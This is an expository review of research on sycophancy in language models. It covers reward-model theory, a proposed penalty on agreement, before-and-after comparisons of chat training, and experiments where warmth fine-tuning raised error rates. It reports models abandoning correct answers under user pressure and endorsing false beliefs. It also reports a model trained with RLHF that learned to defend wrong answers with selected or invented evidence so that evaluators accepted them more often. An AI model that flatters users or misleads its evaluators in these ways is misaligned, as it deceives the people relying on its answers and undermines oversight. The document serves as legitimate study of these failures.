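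Preferences are rarely uniform across pairs, however, so a majority for agreement does not guarantee a positive tilt. Suppose agreement wins 60 per cent of the time in nine tenths of pairs. In the remaining tenth, the agreeing reply is clearly harmful, such as telling the user to double a dose, and wins 1 per cent of the time. Agreement still wins 54 per cent of all comparisons. But the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so on average the reward favours correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average reward can favour correction even when agreement has any overall win rate short of 100 per cent.

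This result is only partly reassuring, because average scores decide whether agreement rises or falls only when optimisation is weak, which in this example means a strength below about 0.1. Above that, training has already made the appalling agreeing replies rare, and the mild preference for the other agreeing replies decides the direction. At strength 1, agreement rises from 20 to about 25 per cent despite the negative tilt.

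So whether training will increase or reduce agreement depends on how the preference varies from pair to pair. We cannot predict the direction from a pooled win rate, which is what Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured in their three datasets.

The exact link between log-odds and tilt also assumes that a single score per answer can reproduce the raters' preferences. Real preferences may not fit, for instance when people prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. The paper constructs a set of four answers for which the average log-odds is +0.32 while the best-fitting reward model has a tilt of −0.07. It also proves a limit on the effect of a poor fit. If all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent, a uniform 60 per cent preference for agreement guarantees a positive tilt only if the reward model's predictions are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

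### Raters who wrote the prompt

Raters may favour an answer that endorses a user's mistake because they find it kinder, even though they know better, or because they share the mistake and think the answer is right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person holds the false belief by definition, while independent raters would share it only sometimes. If the conjecture is right, asking users to rate their own conversations should produce more sycophantic reward models than asking strangers to rate the same conversations.

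The paper contains no test of this, and the data from Meta are only indirect evidence. People on Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, whereas the HH-RLHF crowdworkers judged as if the requests were theirs. On Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 points for high-stakes claims, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points. This is roughly what one would expect if real users hold more firmly to beliefs that matter to them. But the overall gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF, and the two datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

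### How often reward models favour agreement

To find out how common a positive tilt is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' published test set. They kept two of the set's ways of adding a user's opinion: tentatively suggesting a wrong answer (for instance, that unused muscle turns into fat) and asking "Are you sure?" after the model's first answer.

The researchers generated 128 answers to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user's view in 64 and to put factual accuracy first and correct the user in the other 64. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters and all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's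 answer.

The average correction scored higher on the other 60 to 70 per cent of prompts, so weak optimisation against these reward models would make correction more common there. The effect named in the paper's title would therefore occur on only a minority of prompts.

The change in average agreement depends on the size of the tilts and the strength of optimisation. Suppose the model agrees 20 per cent of the time on every prompt, with a tilt of +0.5 on 35 per cent of prompts and −0.5 on the rest. By the figures in the table, optimisation at strength 1 lowers average agreement to about 19 per cent, but at strength 4 it raises it to about 25 per cent. Agreement that starts at 20 per cent can fall by at most 20 points but can rise by up to 80, so under strong optimisation a minority of badly scored prompts can outweigh the majority.

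The figure of 30 to 40 per cent is rough. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone as well as content. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have scored the agreeing answers higher for their encouraging style. Not every prompt contains a mistake either; one printed example asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

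Newer reward models still have this problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a public ranking. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion, so later errors could not be put down to simple ignorance. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. The oldest model did worst, but one of the four newer ones reached 58 per cent, and the other three, which shared a training recipe, ranged from 24 to 43 per cent. This variation suggests that developers can influence the bias, and makes it look less like a fixed consequence of using human preferences.

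### Does the tilt predict behaviour?

Shapira and colleagues next divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-N sampling on each group, drawing the answers from a different model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3. As predicted, when N increased, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative tilt.

The results partly had to come out this way, because the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the answers, and the theorem for best-of-N is exact. The useful finding is that a tilt measured on answers written to instructions carried over to answers that another model gave without such instructions, and that the average score correctly predicted the direction of the change even though selection depends on the highest scores.

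The evidence from training is more limited. A public version of the same Llama model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users more often than the fine-tuned version did. That fits the theory, but the researchers did not train the model against the reward models they had measured, so they can't trace the increase to a known tilt toward agreement in the reward.

The training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues comes closer, although its scores came from an AI judge. They had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded it anyway, such as those for social harmony, which favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the team trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that rewarded the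 value and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group wrongly agreed with users 0.3 percentage points more often than the second. The gap grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9 and 36.9 per cent.

The mathematics predicts a small tilt that grows with continued optimisation. The effect in the experiment was modest, though, and the team had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random gave differences in both directions. The experiment also counts against a suggestion by Shapira and colleagues that feedback from explicit rules or AI judges could avoid the biases of human raters. Such feedback could avoid them, but only if the rules don't introduce the same bias in different words.

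### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward. They require that the trained model agree with false claims no more often than the starting model did. Among all models that meet this condition, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would produce. It turns out that developers can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the score of every answer that endorses the false claim. The subtraction multiplies *m*₁ by *e*^(−*s*λ) and leaves *m*₀ alone. Agreement stays at its starting share when the two are equal, so

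$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the antibiotics example, *m*₁/*m*₀ is *e*^(0.5*s*), so λ is 0.5 at any strength. The penalty lowers the score of agreeing replies to that of corrections, so agreement stays at 20 per cent. Where corrections already carry more weight, the penalty is zero and training is unchanged.

The penalty does not change how answers rank within each group. A sympathetic correction still scores higher than a curt one if raters prefer it, so the model can still learn a pleasant manner. The mathematics treats endorsing a falsehood as one property of an answer, which developers can penalize separately from the others, so it does not support the claim that agreeableness and correction are incompatible.

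But the penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that agrees with 20 per cent of false claims before training still agrees with 20 per cent afterwards. This matters because Yang and colleagues found that the open models they studied had acquired most of their measured sycophancy before preference-based training began. Developers could choose a larger penalty (λ = 1 at strength 1 would bring the 20 per cent down to 13), but the proof that the correction is minimal does not cover that case. Finding a separate λ for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, so the paper suggests a single value for all false-premise prompts, which limits agreement on average but not on every prompt.

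Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but others have tried similar ones. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, a penalty on sycophancy made models' ratings of a text depend less on whether the user claimed to like it.

In practice, the hard part is detecting agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral answer is hard to tell from a soft endorsement. A model in training may also find answers that the detector misses. If the user asks only whether to take the tablets before or after meals, the reply "after meals" contains no explicit endorsement, so a simple detector would not flag it. In the mathematical model, the correcting group includes every answer that doesn't endorse the claim, so the penalty could teach a chat model to avoid the subject instead of correcting the user.

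The formula also applies the penalty only where the user is wrong, so developers need to know which claims are false to avoid penalizing warranted agreement. Fein and colleagues had a similar problem when they removed a direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponded to agreement with the user. The technique had worked well for biases such as a dislike of hedged answers, but with agreement, they could not reduce support for wrong suggestions without also reducing support for right ones or doing other damage.

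### What the idealisation leaves out

The theorems assume a reward model fitted to unlimited data and an optimiser that finds the exact solution. Real training only approximates both, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation errors could change the predicted effect.

The mathematics also treats each prompt in isolation, which may matter more. Under this assumption, rewarding agreement with a user who is right about flu has no effect on the answer to a user who is wrong about it. A real network uses the same parameters for both, so training on one prompt can change the answer to the other. The theorems can't represent this spillover, which includes the general habit of agreeing that Bhattacharjee and colleagues warned about. A real model might therefore become more sycophantic even on prompts where the reward favours correction. Good habits could spread in the same way.

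### An agent that cannot tell agreement from honesty

*Epistemic Traps* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion from a different model. In it, an agent chooses between agreeing with a mistaken user and correcting them, then learns whether its answer was approved. Agreement actually wins approval with probability *p*_S and honesty with probability *p*_H. The agent, however, assumes that the two probabilities sum to 1, so if it believes agreement wins approval with probability θ, it must believe honesty does with probability 1 − θ. Any evidence that raises its estimate for one therefore lowers its estimate for the other.

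Suppose agreement wins approval 60 per cent of the time and honesty 80 per cent. An agent that always agrees infers from its 60 per cent approval rate that honesty would win approval only 40 per cent of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest infers that agreement would win approval only 20 per cent of the time, so it stays honest. With these numbers, the agent settles into agreement if it initially agrees more than 75 per cent of the time. If both options win approval less than half the time, the agent keeps switching, because its current option always looks worse than the alternative. Honesty is the sole stable outcome only when it wins approval more than half the time and agreement wins approval less than half the time.

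Almost all of this follows from the restriction on the agent's beliefs. *Epistemic Traps* proves this using a benchmark agent that can learn the two probabilities separately. That agent is honest whenever honesty earns approval more often, which is the case for half of all possible combinations of the two probabilities. The restricted agent is honest for a quarter of them.

The restriction also doesn't obviously describe RLHF. A reward model scores each answer separately and can score both highly. If raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, the two win rates do add up to 1, so the agent's belief is accurate and the trap disappears. The restriction does harm only with other kinds of feedback, such as a thumbs-up for a single answer, and only if the model confuses agreement with honesty.

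In the experiments in *Epistemic Traps*, six language models chose repeatedly between agreement and honesty, with a record of recent approval and disapproval in the prompt. The models received no training. They were mostly honest when only honesty usually won approval, became stuck on one option or the other when both usually did, and kept switching when neither did. A learner that repeats whatever just earned approval and switches after a failure would behave in much the same way, whether or not it could tell agreement from honesty, so these results do not show that the models confuse the two.

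## Misinformation given to models before and after chat training

A direct way to test whether chat training makes a model less likely to correct users is to give it the same falsehood before and after the training. This requires both versions of the model, but the makers of the leading commercial systems release only the finished assistant, so the evidence comes mainly from small open models.

*Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested the base version and the developer's chat version of four models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

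### One false passage in three places

Han and colleagues took their material from Farm, a dataset of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 can easily answer. Each question comes with a persuasive passage arguing for a wrong option. For example, one question asks which state was the first in the United States. The answer is Delaware, but the passage argues for Virginia, because English colonists founded Jamestown there in 1607. They used 1,464 questions from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), Natural Questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

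Each model first answered the questions without the passages, and then again with them. The misinformation susceptibility rate (MSR) is the share of its correct answers that a passage overturned:

$$\mathrm{MSR} = \frac{|Q_{\text{right alone}} \cap Q_{\text{misled}}|}{|Q_{\text{right alone}}|} \times 100$$

Here *Q*_right alone is the set of questions the model answered correctly without help, and *Q*_misled is the set on which it chose the passage's wrong option. The rate excludes questions the model got wrong from the start, so plain ignorance does not raise it. It still includes lucky guesses, especially on yes-or-no questions.

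The passage appeared in the same user message as the question, in a separate user message, or in a message labelled as the assistant's own. The table gives the rates before and after chat training, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | Same message as the question | Separate user message | Assistant's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.5 → 62.4 | 54.1 → 70.6 | 63.2 → 46.1 |
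| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 → 74.9 | 50.3 → 80.9 | 62.0 → 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.5 → 65.1 | 54.5 → 70.7 | 65.7 → 73.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.1 → 55.1 | 55.9 → 77.1 | 61.8 → 74.4 |

All four base models followed the passage most often when it was labeled as the assistant's. After chat training, three of them followed it most often when it appeared in a separate user message. Only Qwen2.5 still followed it most often when it was labeled as the assistant's. Han and colleagues describe this as a shift in susceptibility from the assistant to the user.

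That description fits only Llama 3, whose susceptibility to misinformation in the assistant's messages fell by 17 points. In the other three models, it rose by 8 to 15 points. Susceptibility to misinformation in a separate user message rose in all four models, by 16 to 31 points.

The rate also rose with other kinds of passage. The table covers passages that argue logically, but Farm has other versions that rely on credibility or emotion. With a separate user message, the rate rose in all 36 combinations of model, question set and kind of passage. The emotional passages had been the least effective against the base models, and in three of the four pairs their effect grew the most. For Llama 3.1, the average rate with emotional passages went from 37 to 78.

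### Obedience or belief

Part of the increase may be due to instruction following, which chat training teaches. The system prompt told the models to choose an answer "based on the document", so a model that answers "Virginia" may be following that instruction.

Han and colleagues checked this by adding a sentence that told the models to rely on their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. On Natural Questions, this cut GPT-4o's average rate by 69 per cent and GPT-4o mini's by 20 per cent, while the rates for the four open chat models hardly changed. Most of the effect in GPT-4o therefore came from the instruction. The open models may really have accepted the passages, or they may be less responsive to system prompts.

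The labels may also have meant less to the base models. Chat models learn special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, whereas the researchers had to write role labels by hand for the base models. A base model continues text, and a speaker who has just argued for Virginia will probably answer "Virginia". That may be why the assistant's label had the strongest effect before chat training.

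The test also differs from a conversation with a mistaken user. In the test, the user supplies a document without saying that they believe it. The model must answer by naming an option, without explanation, so it can't point out the falsehood even if it resists it.

Finally, the comparison covers everything the developers did between the base model and the released model. Han and colleagues call all of this instruction tuning and note that the developers do not disclose its details. The results therefore cannot show how much preference-based training contributed.

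### Earlier comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared OpenAI's base model GPT-3 with its chat-trained successor, InstructGPT, on TruthfulQA. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers more often. The paper's introduction says about twice as often, while its results section calls the improvements "small but significant". One version of the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3. On tasks that required keeping to a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3.

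The paper also contains an early example of an uncorrected false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including one from "some experts" that a sock helps the brain return from its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few prompts with false premises for the model to learn to handle them. They attributed another fault, needless hedging, to the raters, whom they had told to reward humility, but they did not blame the raters for this one.

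The example does not show that training made the problem worse. GPT-3 also accepted the premise, answering that eating socks gives a taste of enlightenment, and the paper does not report how often either model made this kind of mistake.

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, compared Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B with their chat versions. Each model played a tour guide who knew how much each colour and pattern added to a mushroom's taste. The guide made one statement to a tourist, who then picked one of three mushrooms. A statement was honest if it was true and helpful if it led to a better choice, so it could be one without the other. For example, if spots are worth +1, "Spots are +2" is false but may still lead the tourist to the best mushroom. When choosing from 30 statements, both chat models were more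 honest and more helpful than their base models.

In another experiment, the guide could only make a given statement or stay silent, and the statements were chosen to set honesty against helpfulness. The researchers assumed that the guide maximises

$$U = \lambda\, U_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\lambda)\, U_{\text{honest}}$$

and estimated λ from its choices. Both base models favoured helpfulness, and both chat models were more balanced. The comparison is cleaner for Mixtral, because Llama 2 often gave the same response to everything when it answered without reasoning first.

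These results are evidence against the idea that chat training must make models less honest to make them more useful. They provide less evidence about agreement, because the tourist has no prior beliefs for the guide to correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, isolated the reinforcement learning stage by starting from models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. In one run, the team trained it against a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. People had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Their approval rate was 9.4 percentage points higher after training, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose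 from 47 to 70 per cent. Results were similar with a second reward model, where approval rose by 6.0 points, and on a programming task, where it rose by 14.3 points.

The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. This is a failure of truthfulness, but not quite sycophancy, because the people judging the answers had no prior belief for the model to agree with. It resembles what Sharma and colleagues found when crowdworkers chose well-written falsehoods. The model was wrong about as often as before, but its errors were harder to catch.

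*Machine Bullshit* reports a broader change of this kind, a shift towards indifference to truth after RLHF. The paper measures this shift with a Bullshit Index and distinguishes four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, paltering (misleading with true statements), weasel words and unverified claims. One of its tests has 2,400 scenarios for 100 AI assistants. It also reports that having models reason before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular. Like the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the paper is mainly about what models assert themselves, and less about what they let users assert.

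### A passing claim and an objection

Several studies from 2026 follow open models through each stage of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different stages) from five families, including three of the four pairs that Han and colleagues used. They put one sentence, such as "I think the answer is B", before a multiple-choice question. When the sentence named a wrong option, the chat models abandoned fewer correct answers than their base models, the opposite of what Han and colleagues found.

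To explain this, Yao and colleagues measured how firmly a model held its answer and how far the claim moved it:

$$\text{lead} = \ln \frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{lead without the claim} - \text{lead with the claim}$$

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its original lead. Suppose a base model gives the right option a probability of 60 per cent and the suggested one 20 per cent. Its lead is ln 3, or about 1.1, so a push of 2 changes its answer. If the chat model gives the same options 96 and 1 per cent, its lead is about 4.6, and the same push is too small to change its answer.

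Chat training made the typical lead of a model's answer over the user's 2 to 20 times larger, without a matching gain in accuracy. The user's claim reduced that lead by as much as before, so the chat models kept more of their answers only because they were surer of them. This also makes them less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user is right.

Much of the shift toward the suggested answer also had little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse any answer, had between 50% and 100% of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. The base models already gave more weight to more reliable sources, such as a professor over a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and chat training mostly preserved that order.

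Han and colleagues probably got a different result because they put stronger pressure on their models. The models read a whole argument and were told to answer from it, which may have been enough to overcome even a large lead. Length alone is a poor explanation, since extending the passage from one paragraph to three did not consistently raise their rates.

When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept the answer. The chat-trained models gave up their correct answers more often at every level of certainty. The released models gave up more than half of their least certain answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of the most certain fifth. When the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", naming a wrong option, the chat-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100 per cent of questions. The same sentence placed before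 the question had swayed them on only 12 to 52 per cent.

In most of the families, this readiness to switch hardly depended on the model's initial confidence. Qwen2.5's chat model was an exception, switching on about a quarter of its most confident answers. Its base model switched on more of them, so chat training does not have to produce this fault. The comparison includes only three base models because the fourth, OLMo 2, stopped giving usable answers in the second turn.

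Other base models have changed their answers more readily. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) studied 741 checkpoints from 30 model families. Its main test describes an action, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another, and then had the user disagree. They compared the results with those after a neutral remark from the user, since models sometimes change a verdict without any pressure.

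In most model families, the tendency to give in to an opposing opinion appeared before chat training. In OLMo 3 7B, it rose sharply late in the text-prediction stage, when the developers added data containing instructions. Before the rise, an opposing opinion increased the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points, and within 2,000 training steps it increased that chance by 59 points. In Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, the main rise was from 10 to 27 points, during supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 families, the typical change between the base model and the final model was 11 points, in either direction.

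The two studies probably disagree about base models because Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers that each model had produced, while Huang and Cai challenged verdicts that they had written themselves and that the model might not have produced. Half of those verdicts were wrong, so some of the changes were improvements. The OLMo 3 result also complicates the comparison of models before and after chat training, since a recent base model may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text.

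Huang and Cai found a clearer effect of chat training when they looked at individual questions. Given an opposing opinion, two chat models built on the same Llama 3.1 base could change their verdicts on quite different questions. In the peanut example, the opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12 to 94 per cent in Hermes 3, but only from 49 to 60 per cent in Meta's own chat model. Models with similar average rates can therefore have different weaknesses, and testing one may not show where another built on the same base will fail.

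### Preference-based training on its own

To measure what preference-based training adds, researchers have to compare the resulting model with the fine-tuned model it started from. Yang and colleagues did this with SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Besides the tests of changed answers and of validation, they used a test that Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in 2022. In this test, a user describes their background and views, then asks the model to choose between two positions on a debatable question in politics, philosophy or language research. A model that ignored the user's description would match the user's view about half the time.

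Yao and colleagues summarise the 2022 results as showing that large base models already agreed with the user's stated view, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor removed this tendency. Later work found that larger base models agreed more. But a rerun of part of the test on OpenAI's models found little or no sycophancy in the base models and clear agreement only in later instruction-tuned models, so the pattern does not hold for every developer.

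In Yang and colleagues' models, agreement on this test rose from about 72 per cent in all three base models to 92 to 94 per cent by the end of training. Preference-based training added nothing in SmolLM3, 2.2 points in OLMo 3 and 7.2 in Tülu 3. OLMo 3's largest rise, 11.7 points, came afterwards, during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Rewarding correct answers to tasks evidently does not stop a model from echoing its user's opinions. These questions have no agreed answer, though, so echoing the user is not the same as accepting a factual mistake.

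In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with factual questions. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly, and 11 kinds of objection, from "Are you sure?" to "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." OLMo 3 abandoned 12 per cent of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32 per cent after preference-based training with DPO.

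The cause was which model had written the training answers. In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the preferred answer always came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model writes better answers, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection. Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, and it gave up 35 per cent of its correct answers. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as preferred, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. The prompts and answers were the same in both runs, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference.

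DPO has this effect because it trains on the contrast between two answers. If model *C* writes every preferred answer and model *R* every rejected one, the reward that best explains the choices is

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

which is high for anything that *C* is more likely to write than *R*. A model trained on this reward moves towards *C* in general, including in how it handles objections. The researchers tried 15 pairs of writers, and the logarithm of the ratio between the writers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models. Six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers had similar effects. Simply imitating the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase.

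Of some 260,000 pairs in the training data, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6 per cent of the time. Shapira and colleagues' theorems suggest that such data should have made agreement with false premises rarer. The model still became more likely to abandon correct answers, because training on some prompts affected its answers to others, an effect the theorems leave out.

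Preference-based training can also make a model give in to misinformation less often, as it did with Tülu 3. Its developers had a GPT model judge answers from many different writers. Blank and colleagues found that the official DPO stage slightly reduced the rate of giving in. Yao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, who used different objections, also measured a reduction at that stage. When Blank and colleagues instead trained the same fine-tuned model on pairs from the large and small Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

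Yang and colleagues had measured a rise of only about 3 points at OLMo 3's DPO stage. Their objections grew steadily stronger and ended with citations. The fine-tuned model already gave in to most of them, so milder objections left more room for an increase.

### What separates the results

Results suggesting that models correct misinformation less after chat training come mostly from tests that pressure the model, either with a document it should use or with an objection to its answer. Results suggesting more correction come from plain questions, as on TruthfulQA, or from a single remark before the question. After chat training, the same model may give the correct answer more reliably when asked and still drop it more readily when the user objects.

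Comparisons with a base model include the effect of supervised fine-tuning, which accounts for most of the change in several model families. The direction of the change from preference-based training alone depends on the data. The two versions of Tülu 3 are good evidence that such training can make a model less willing to stand by a correct answer, but does not always do so.

This is weaker evidence about human raters. In Tülu 3's preference data, and nearly all of OLMo 3's, the preferred answers were chosen by a GPT judge or according to which model wrote them, not by people. Human votes were used both in Wen and colleagues' experiment and in training Claude 2, during which Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased. But Wen and colleagues measured how convincing wrong answers became, not whether the model corrected its users. Most of the other tests don't measure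 how often models correct users either, because they count how often a model keeps or chooses an answer.

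## Training models to be warm and supportive

Developers change many things at once during chat training, so comparing models before and after it can't isolate the effect of an agreeable manner. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to change only the tone. They trained five chat models to answer more warmly, then checked whether the models made more mistakes and agreed more often with users who were wrong.

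### The same answers in a warmer tone

The Oxford Internet Institute team took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly, containing 3,667 answers. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each answer in the style of a close, supportive friend, adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings while preserving every factual detail. They then compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals to check that the facts had been preserved.

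They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the warm answers. All five scored higher on an automatic measure of warmth, which is based on whether a text seems more likely to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' answers warmer.

The test questions came from four sets: general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical examinations (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (Disinfo). The models replied in free text, and GPT-4o marked as correct any reply that contained the right answer, so most of the errors it recorded should be clear mistakes. For example, the version of GPT-4o trained to be warm named the Second World War as the deadliest war in which the United States took no part, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

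The warm models had higher error rates on every question set, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusts for differences between models and question sets.

The researchers also added sentences to the questions describing the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model, or how much depended on the answer. When the user expressed sadness ("I'm feeling down about everything lately"), the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than that of the originals. When the user admired or deferred to the model, the difference was 5.2 points. In another version, the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief, and the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher.

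### Averages and extremes

The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average of 7.43 because the larger figures come from particular models under particular conditions. The preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), lists them separately. The table shows some of the preprint's figures for the increase in errors after warmth training, in percentage points.

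| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sadness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

The full list has 90 combinations of model, added context and presence of a false belief. The increase reaches 10 points in about a third of them, nearly all from Mistral Small and Qwen2.5, and exceeds 20 points in four, all from Qwen2.5. The abstract's range therefore describes the upper third of the results. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) used only the top of the range when they announced the paper on their institute's website, writing that warmth made chatbots "up to 30% less accurate".

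The average for sadness also combines opposite results, since sadness made the effect of warmth training much larger in both Llama models and in Qwen2.5 but smaller in GPT-4o and Mistral Small.

Only part of the 11-point figure for false beliefs reflects greater sycophancy. Across all the contexts, the warm models made 7.6 points more errors than the originals even when the user stated no belief, so the belief accounts for only the other 3.4. A false belief added about 5 points to the error rate of the original models and about 8 to that of the warm ones. On plain questions, the warm versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small were no easier to sway than the originals.

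The paper also reports that warm models are about 40 per cent more likely to affirm a false belief. That figure seems to be based on the rise in all errors on questions with a false belief, from roughly 24 to 35 per cent, so it includes mistakes the models would have made without hearing the belief. In this experiment, warmth training mainly made the models less accurate in general and, to a smaller extent, more deferential.

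### What the controls rule out

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the warm models on broad knowledge, school mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. Scores barely changed, except that Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.8 to 55.2 per cent on knowledge. A general loss of ability is therefore unlikely to explain the warm models' errors in the four larger models, though it could in the smallest. The results also make it unlikely that the training had simply weakened the models' safeguards.

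A second possible explanation for the warm models' errors was that their answers were shorter and left out the correct information. Their answers averaged 734 characters, against 877 for the original models. But a reduction of 100 characters was associated with an error rate only 0.32 points higher, and after adjusting for length, warmth still raised the error rate by 6.99 points.

In the most informative control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a cold tone. GPT-4o had removed the friendly language and kept the information. Across conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations does not have to reduce accuracy. The control also helps address the concern that GPT-4o might have introduced mistakes while making the answers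 warmer. According to their preprint, GPT-4o made the cold answers from the warm ones, so any such mistakes should have harmed the cold models too.

But the researchers acknowledge that the cold answers were also more concise and more focused on information, so learning to answer this way may explain some of the difference between the warm and cold models.

Finally, the team left the models unchanged and put the instructions for warmth in the system prompt, to test whether warmth could lower accuracy without fine-tuning. Accuracy fell in Qwen2.5, by about 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. But in Llama 3.1 70B, the warm prompt raised average accuracy in 15 of 18 conditions. It lowered accuracy only when the user stated a false belief and was also sad, angry or facing high stakes. The paper correctly describes the effect of prompting as smaller and less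 consistent than that of fine-tuning, but in Llama the effect was mostly in the opposite direction.

### Learning a manner without raters

These models were trained by supervised fine-tuning, without anyone comparing or scoring answers. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a model learns an agreeable style, not the effects of preference-based training, and it can't show that raters cause sycophancy.

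The experiment may still reveal something about earlier training, because all five models were finished chat models when it began. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two sources for the link between warmth and error. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model could pick up the association from human writing. Alternatively, raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness. In that case, the fine-tuning would have strengthened a link that preference-based training had already made. Training base models on the same warm answers would help separate these explanations, but the team did not do this.

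Whatever its source, the link meant that training also changed behavior it was not meant to change. The rewritten answers were meant to keep their facts, but models trained to imitate them made new factual mistakes on other questions. Blank and colleagues found the same kind of effect with preference data, where training on ordinary answers changed how readily a model gave in to objections.

### A control with the original answers

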